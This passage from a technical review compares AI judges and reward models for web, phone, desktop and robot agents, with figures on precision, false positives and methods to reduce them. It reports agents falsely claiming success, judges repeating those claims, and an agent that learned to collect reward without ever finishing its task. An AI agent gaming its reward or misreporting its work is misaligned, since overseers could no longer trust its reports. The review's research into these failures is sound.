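Since Pan and colleagues' study, other groups have tested many more judges of agents that use websites, phones and desktop programs. Their input often includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and screenshots. A judge's precision is the share of the runs it accepted that actually succeeded.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labelled runs by four agents on five web-task benchmarks. The table compares some of the judges with the benchmarks' handwritten tests.

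| Judge | Evidence about the pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text version of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | Text version of the final page | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, in Pan and colleagues' design | Caption of the final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, in Pan and colleagues' design | Final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
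| Llama 3.3, in the NNetNav design | Summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Handwritten tests | Depends on the task | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The handwritten tests had higher precision but missed 44% of the successes, often because the agent had worded a correct answer differently.

Replacing the screenshot with a caption made almost no difference when GPT-4o did both the captioning and the judging. NNetNav's design is closer to ELLM's transition captioner because a language model describes what changed after each action. Its precision was 15 points lower than that of the same Llama model given the final page. The drop can't be due to a weaker model, but the descriptions may not account for all of it because NNetNav also used a different grading method.

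Many errors occurred because the judge accepted the agent's account as true. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, after several failed attempts to apply a search filter, the agent claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

More recent models haven't eliminated this problem. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 new runs from websites, phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. They consider a few judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, accurate enough to trust but too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires. Cheaper open models did much worse.

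On a subset of 284 hard runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time. Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these runs, so the judges would do better on ordinary ones. The judges also rejected real successes far less often than they accepted failed runs in which the agent declared success, and this bias is more worrying for training than their low accuracy. Because the judges share the bias, agreement from a second judge adds less assurance than agreement from an independent one would.

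Sun and colleagues also trained two smaller judges, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples. The second stage of training targeted false claims of success. These judges came closest to the accuracy of the reliable commercial models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. As with RoboReward, training them specifically to judge made up for much of the difference in size.

### Better evidence for the same judgment

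A stronger reward model can still make false positives when its input doesn't show whether the task succeeded. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports that a VLM judge agreed well with people on desktop tasks but made false positives when the recorded actions looked successful and another window covered the actual result.

A judge can avoid this by checking the application itself. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application before it writes its checks. The table compares this verifier with a judge that relies on a VLM.

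| Tasks | Judge | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | VLM | 79.3% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VLM | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 13.9% |

The verifier halved the false positive rate on both sets of tasks. It left about a fifth of the runs undecided and counted them as failures, which keeps false positives down but can withhold deserved rewards. Its recall was higher than the VLM judge's on AndroidWorld and slightly lower on OSWorld.

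On a third set, ScienceBoard, the VLM judge's false positive rate was 24.8%, a little lower than on OSWorld. Yet its precision was only 42.9%, because the agents succeeded less often. The published rates imply a success rate of about 24% on ScienceBoard, compared with 44% on OSWorld.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, improved the way a judge uses screenshots. Their verifier first writes criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives those screenshots priority over the agent's claims. They report false positive rates of 1 to 8%, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, two earlier judges.

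The new verifier uses GPT-5.2, while the standard versions of the earlier judges use o4-mini and GPT-4o, so the underlying model may explain some of the difference, but Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's design. Over 32 rounds of changes, its agreement with human labels rose from near 0 to about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Better criteria alone produced roughly half of the gain.

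### Training captioners to avoid unsupported claims

The captioners in ELLM and DLLM learned by imitating example captions. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CuRe, a method that instead rewards a captioner for claims that the video supports.

The captioner writes eight captions for each video. A large VLM splits each caption into small claims and checks every claim against the video. It then matches the supported claims to those in a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. Within each category of claim, the precision part of the reward is

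p = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) / C

where C is the number of claims, S the number that the video supports, and M the number of supported claims that match the reference. A caption with 10 claims, of which 8 are supported and 5 match, scores (5 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.65. Without the two unsupported claims it would score 6.5 / 8 = 0.81, so the captioner has a reason to leave them out.

A second part of the reward measures how much of the reference the caption covers, because otherwise the captioner could score well by writing very little. This part also limits the credit for details that are not in the reference. Without that limit, the captioner could raise its reward by adding correct but redundant details, which is another form of reward hacking.

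Gao and colleagues tested the captions on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description. Precision was 31.4% after training by imitation, 36.5% after further training with one overall grade per caption, and 48.2% with CuRe. Recall fell slightly, from 38.8% after imitation to 36.3% with CuRe.

A larger captioner did not have the same effect. On the same test, precision (the share of described events that matched the reference) was 33.4% for the standard Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters and 29.5% for the version with 235 billion, though the larger model found more of the reference events. Some unmatched events may have been real, since the reference can leave things out.

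Gao and colleagues did not test using their captioner to reward an agent. In the closest test, another model answered questions about a video from its caption alone. The average score was 53.7 with CuRe's captions and 48.1 with those of the standard model of the same size. CuRe's captions were still weak on a benchmark of fine motion and the order of events, which a captioner would have to describe correctly to distinguish climbing up from climbing down.

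Better captions would also not stop a cosine comparison from matching "chop tree" with "chop grass". Long captions could add false matches if the reward model compared every claim in them with every goal.

### Do agents find the errors that remain?

Most of these measurements suggest that better models make fewer mistakes in recognizing events and understanding instructions. They provide little evidence about whether an agent will find the remaining mistakes, because the judges graded recorded runs by agents that had not trained on the judges' verdicts. A judge that accepts written claims of success may make few errors on such runs. But if it supplied the reward, an agent could learn to write the claim without doing the task.

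In *MobileGym* (2026), the judge Qwen3.6-Plus got 8.5% of a phone agent's runs wrong before the agent was trained and 11.9% wrong afterward. The paper attributes the increase to the trained agent's more complex runs, which contain more statements that can mislead the judge. But the sample had only 118 runs. If half of them came from each agent, the increase is from five errors to seven. GPT-5.4 had the same overall error rate on these runs, so the errors were not limited to one model. The paper used the judge to evaluate the agents on real phones rather than to train them, so the comparison can't show what an agent would learn from the judge's rewards.

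The better evidence comes from experiments that trained agents with reward models of varying accuracy and measured the agents' true success. Baumli and colleagues found that more accurate models produced better agents, and Lee and colleagues found the same in simulation. If agents always found and exploited the remaining errors, a model's accuracy on recordings should have predicted the agents' success less well.

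However, both experiments limited how much reward an agent could gain from a false positive. Baumli and colleagues ended the episode at the first reward. Lee and colleagues gave one reward at the end of each episode. They also started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, so the agents probably spent less time in unusual situations. Rocamonde and colleagues gave a reward at every step, but the goal was to hold a pose, so correct rewards were also supposed to repeat.

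Huang and colleagues' agents had far more opportunity to exploit errors because they could collect rewards repeatedly during long tasks. Their reward models were built on CLIP and similar encoders. Repeating those experiments with a current generative VLM and checking its precision at several points during training would show whether a stronger model solves the problem or only makes the errors harder to find.

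## What reduces false positives, and what does it cost?

Researchers have reduced false positives by requiring more certainty before the reward model gives a reward, by rewording its instructions, and by training it on failed attempts. Most of these methods also make the reward model miss more real successes. Their requirements range from a few labelled demonstrations to the true task reward.

### Stricter thresholds

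*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter threshold while training a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts into a bowl. The arm first attempted each task in the real world. A world model then generated videos of many more attempts, and a VLM judged whether each video showed a success. The policy learned by imitating the attempts that passed, so each false positive added a failed attempt to the examples it imitated.

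The VLM accepted too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no. A generative VLM computes a probability for each possible answer before it outputs one, so the researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 trajectories they had labelled by hand.

| | Yes/no answer | "Yes" probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
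| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

The stricter rule removed six of the eight false positives but also rejected five of the 15 successes the VLM had recognized. The false positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, and recall fell from 68% to 45%. At these rates, the robot would copy about 53 failures for every 100 real successes if it used the yes/no answer, and 20 if it used the stricter rule.

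Losing successes does little harm here because imagined attempts are easy to generate. The researchers generated 500 per task in each round, compared with 50 real ones, and could make up for the lower recall by generating 50% more. The same rule would be a bigger problem for a robot that learned only from real attempts, because more than half of its successes would earn no reward.

With only 18 failures in the sample, two of them wrongly judged successful, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Guo and colleagues also don't report training a robot on the yes/no verdicts, so we don't know how much the threshold helped the robot learn. Their full method raised the average success rate from 46.0% to 86.8% over two rounds, while a robot that imitated only its successful real attempts reached 75.2%.

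A confidence threshold removes errors to which the VLM assigns a low probability of success, whatever caused them. If the VLM assigns a 95% probability that a badly placed block is stable, the failure still passes the threshold. The method needs no true reward during training, but someone has to label enough trajectories to measure how many false positives each threshold removes and how many real successes it rejects.

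### Calibrating the threshold on true matches

Huang and colleagues calculate their threshold from data. It is part of BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), a reward function they designed for encoder VLMs:

reward = max(1{p ≥ q} − p(l), 0)

Here p is the similarity score between the agent's recent trajectory and the current instruction l, and q is the threshold. The term 1{p ≥ q} is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, p(l), lowers the reward for instructions that match very often. BiMI rewards the agent once for each instruction and then moves on to the next.

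The researchers score a set of trajectories that fulfil their instructions, then choose q so that at least 90% of the scores reach it. With 100 such trajectories, q is about the tenth-lowest score. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses known cases to guarantee how often new cases of the same kind will pass.

The guarantee limits missed successes to about 10% but doesn't limit false positives, because the threshold q is calculated without failed trajectories. A q of 0.6 would be the same whether 2% or 70% of failures scored above it. In Crafter, for example, the X-CLIP model recognized almost every true match, but most of the pairs it accepted were wrong. Huang and colleagues' choice of threshold draws on a statistical result about minimizing false predictions at the guaranteed recall, but even the minimum can be high when failures and successes get similar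 scores.

The guarantee on missed successes can also fail during training, because the calibration trajectories resemble expert behavior. An agent early in training may get a lower score if it reaches the right place in an unusual way.

To limit false positives, a designer can calibrate on failures instead. If the threshold q is just above the highest score among n failures, the chance that another failure of the same kind passes is at most 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1% therefore requires 99 failures. If the agent reaches its goal in only one of 1,000 transitions, making half of its rewards correct would require about 1,100 failures. But this calibration doesn't limit how many successes are missed. The failures must also resemble the agent's current mistakes, which change as it learns.

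### The published rule doesn't match the guarantee

As printed, Huang and colleagues' algorithm for choosing q would not deliver their guarantee. It sets q at the 90th percentile of the true matches' similarity scores. With 100 different scores, that is the 90th-lowest, so only 11 true matches reach it. The algorithm would therefore miss 89% of the true matches, when the guarantee allows it to miss about 10%.

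Recall was 0.95 to 0.98 when the researchers tested their reward models on recordings, so they probably didn't use the printed rule in those tests. The mistake may come from versions of conformal prediction that score how badly a case fits. The 90th percentile is right for those scores, but the guarantee requires roughly the 10th for similarity scores.

Huang and colleagues describe q in BiMI as a high confidence threshold, but nine out of ten true matches reach it, and many failures may reach it too. If they do, much of BiMI's protection against false positives must come from giving the reward only once.

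### Smaller rewards for frequent matches

BiMI deducts p(l) on the assumption that a reward that arrives all the time is probably unreliable. After each round of training, it counts how often each instruction's score reached the threshold and divides each count by the total, so the shares add up to 1.

Suppose "climb down the ladder" accounts for 60% of recent matches and "grab the key" for 2%. The next ladder match earns a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the next key match earns 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the ladder's score is below the threshold, the formula gives 0 − 0.6, which the maximum raises to 0, so the reward is never negative.

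The deduction comes from mutual information, which measures how much the trajectory reveals about which instruction the agent fulfilled. For a single match, the original formula is log p(l | τ) − log p(l), where p(l | τ) is the probability that trajectory τ fulfils the instruction. With p(l | τ) = 1, the reward would be 0.51 for the ladder and 3.91 for the key. Huang and colleagues drop the logarithms to make training more stable, which also keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

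Counting matches requires no labels, but it can't distinguish a frequent error from a frequent success. The deduction also depends on an instruction's share of all matches, not on how often it matches. If all 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge produced false matches equally often, each would have a share of about 1%, and every false match would earn about 0.99, however many there were. With only one instruction, the share would always be 1, so even a real success would earn nothing.

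### What BiMI achieved

The next table gives scores for agents with and without BiMI. "Binary only" means the one-time reward without the deduction. As before, DEIR is the exploration bonus, and all agents learned with PPO and received the game's own reward.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
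| PixL2R, binary only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| ELLM-, binary only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues calculate BiMI's improvements relative to the same reward models without BiMI or DEIR. The largest is 364%, for PixL2R with BiMI and DEIR in Minigrid. But DEIR alone, which uses no language reward, would show an improvement of about 348% by the same measure. We therefore have to compare the last two rows with DEIR alone to see whether the language reward is worth adding.

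In Minigrid, the language reward with BiMI added at most two points to DEIR's score of 55.5, which is within the standard deviations of 2.2 and 6.2. Without BiMI, the same reward models lowered DEIR's score to 17.3 and 30.9, so BiMI removed nearly all of the harm.

The language reward clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI with DEIR scored 0.267, which is what an agent would score if it always completed the same five of the 97 instructions and no others. DEIR alone scored 0.174, equivalent to just over three instructions. Agents with BiMI also picked up the key in the first room more often. Maps of their rewards show that the rewards clustered at important places, with very little for falling off cliffs. Without DEIR, BiMI barely improved on plain PPO. Huang and colleagues think BiMI's rewards are too rare for an agent to find without a bonus that keeps it exploring between them.

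In Crafter, the best agent with BiMI scored 13.1, lower than plain PPO's 16.8. The fixed walkthrough remained a handicap. Adding the deduction for frequent matches to the binary reward also lowered PixL2R's score from 10.7 to 8.0 and ELLM-'s from 11.1 to 9.4.

Huang and colleagues explain that staying alive in Crafter requires repeating actions such as drinking. Each time the agent drinks, the share of matches for "drink water" grows. If drinking makes up half of all recent matches, the reward for it drops to 0.5. An agent that gets better at surviving therefore receives less reward for the behavior that keeps it alive.

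The binary reward produced most of the gain in Minigrid, where it raised PixL2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2. It replaced graded scores with a single reward, lowered the maximum reward per instruction from 2 to 1, and moved on to the next instruction after one match. The experiments don't separate the effects of these changes.

Moving on after one match also has a drawback. The older designs needed at least two matches to reach the cap of 2.0. With BiMI, a single false match is enough to skip an instruction that the agent has not carried out, so one false positive also causes a false negative.

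BiMI mainly limits the damage from cosine comparisons that confuse similar instructions or accept incomplete ones, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish them. Calibration requires trajectories paired with correct instructions. The agents in these tests also received the game's own reward. On recordings, the threshold missed 2 to 5% of successes, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many successes BiMI missed during training.

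### Rewording the instruction

A generative VLM may label a failure as a success because the instruction doesn't specify what counts as success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that a VLM often reported success in pick-and-place tasks as soon as the robot picked up the object. Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the agent starts training and leaves the VLM unchanged.

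The method needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the task, with labels marking when the task was complete. For every frame in a demonstration, the researchers make a clip that runs from the start to that frame, which turns a few recordings into many clips. Most of these clips end before the robot has finished.

One VLM, the critic, uses the current instruction to judge the clips. A second VLM receives the instruction, the critic's error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. If the new instruction gets a better score, it replaces the old one. The score is

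score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. After 100 proposals, the researchers keep the best instruction for the whole of the agent's training. The table shows the result for a simulated robot that has to put a can in its place.

| | Original instruction | Best instruction found |
|---|---|---|
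| Finished clips accepted | 100% | 68.8% |
| Unfinished clips accepted | 26.1% | 0% |
| Score | 0.749 | 1.007 |

The formula puts almost all its weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that made the critic reject everything would score 1.00, well above the original instruction and the same as one that made the critic accept every success and only 1% of the unfinished clips. The search sometimes gets stuck on instructions that make the critic reject everything, so the researchers repeat it ten times with different starting points and two sizes of VLM. Each search takes 1.5 to 4 hours, but Demo2Reward adds no computing time once the agent starts training.

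Losing almost a third of the successes can be worthwhile when success is rare. Suppose a beginner agent succeeds in 1 of 100 episodes, and the critic makes errors at the same rates as on the clips. The agent would receive about 26 false rewards for each correct one with the original instruction, and no false rewards with the new instruction.

However, the 0% false positive rate probably won't hold in training. Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same three demonstrations they had used to choose the instruction. If the true rate were 1%, only about 41% of the beginner's rewards would be correct. The unfinished clips also come from attempts that went on to succeed, so the test didn't include a can that the robot had dropped in the wrong place.

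The instructions that the search finds list visible signs of success and details to ignore, such as a slight rotation of an object. Some match the critic's interpretation of the image better than they match the actual scene. One instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper's position created a misleading image. The researchers warn that such an instruction may stop working if the scene looks different during training.

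They then trained agents using rewards from the critic. To show what can go wrong, they first rewarded an agent at every step using an original, unimproved instruction. The agent, which had to assemble a nut, earned more and more learned reward without ever completing the task. In the main tests, agents received a single reward at the end of each episode.

On four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% and did better than every other VLM reward the researchers tried. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, agents did almost as well as with the true reward. Agents trained with RoboReward 8B, the most accurate grader in Lee and colleagues' comparison, had no meaningful success on any of the four tasks. Agents also learned the can task better with the new instruction, even though the VLM using it missed almost a third of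 the clips that showed the task finished.

In a test where a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward used 10 demonstrations. After about 100 episodes, the robot succeeded about as often as with the true reward, and 20% more often than with the original instruction. This was only one task, with three training runs per reward. In all of these experiments, the agents could also learn from demonstrations, which probably made missed rewards less harmful than they would be for an agent learning from scratch.

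### Training on near misses

Reward models often accept near misses as successes, partly because recordings of experts contain few near misses. Demo2Reward creates them with little effort by cutting successful recordings short, as Lee and colleagues also did when they trained RoboReward. A shortened recording shows an unfinished task, but not a mistake such as a robot knocking over a stack of blocks.

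Researchers can collect real failures by running the current policy on the task. In each of two rounds, Guo and colleagues recorded 50 attempts at each of five kinds of task and labelled them as successes or failures. They used data from the first round to fine-tune the VLM used to judge success, and data from both rounds to fine-tune the world model that generated new attempts. Many of the failures were probably near misses, since the robot already succeeded almost half the time.

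The paper doesn't report how much this training improved the VLM, but it does test the world model. The test feeds the model the actions from 50 real clips of the robot handling objects, then compares the predicted outcome with the real one.

| World model's training | Failures imagined as successes | Successes imagined as failures |
|---|---|---|
| With expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
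| With the robot's own attempts as well | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

A stricter threshold could not have removed these 11 errors. If the world model generates video of a neat stack where the real blocks would have fallen, the VLM correctly classifies the video as showing a stack, but the robot still imitates actions that fail. Training on the robot's own attempts corrected almost all of these errors and added two false negatives, too few to tell whether this training makes false negatives more common.

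The method's main drawback is the labelled robot time it requires, 250 attempts per round in this case. A reward model trained on near misses may also start rejecting untidy successes, because they resemble the failures it has learned to reject. The examples also become outdated. A robot that has stopped dropping blocks may start placing them slightly off center, and a VLM fine-tuned only in the first round has seen few attempts like that. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided this problem by continually training their reward model on the agent's latest states.

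### Adding a policy that follows the task reward

*FuRL* (2024), by Fu and colleagues, limits the harm from false positives without removing them. It pairs the VLM reward with a second policy that learns from the task reward. Huang and colleagues describe the second policy as a parallel exploration policy that helps the agent escape local optima created by faulty rewards.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that earns false rewards for walking to the locked door may never look for the key. A policy that learns only from the game's reward earns nothing for staying at the door, so it can take the agent to parts of the room that the first policy doesn't explore. But the second policy may also struggle on a long task, because the reward is sparse and it has little guidance toward it.

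This approach doesn't depend on why a reward was false, so it can help with errors in captions, comparisons and verdicts. Adding the second policy doesn't withhold any rewards, so it causes no extra false negatives. But it requires the true task reward during training, so it can't be used for pretraining without a task reward, or for a robot whose only evidence of success is a camera image, unless a person labels the results.
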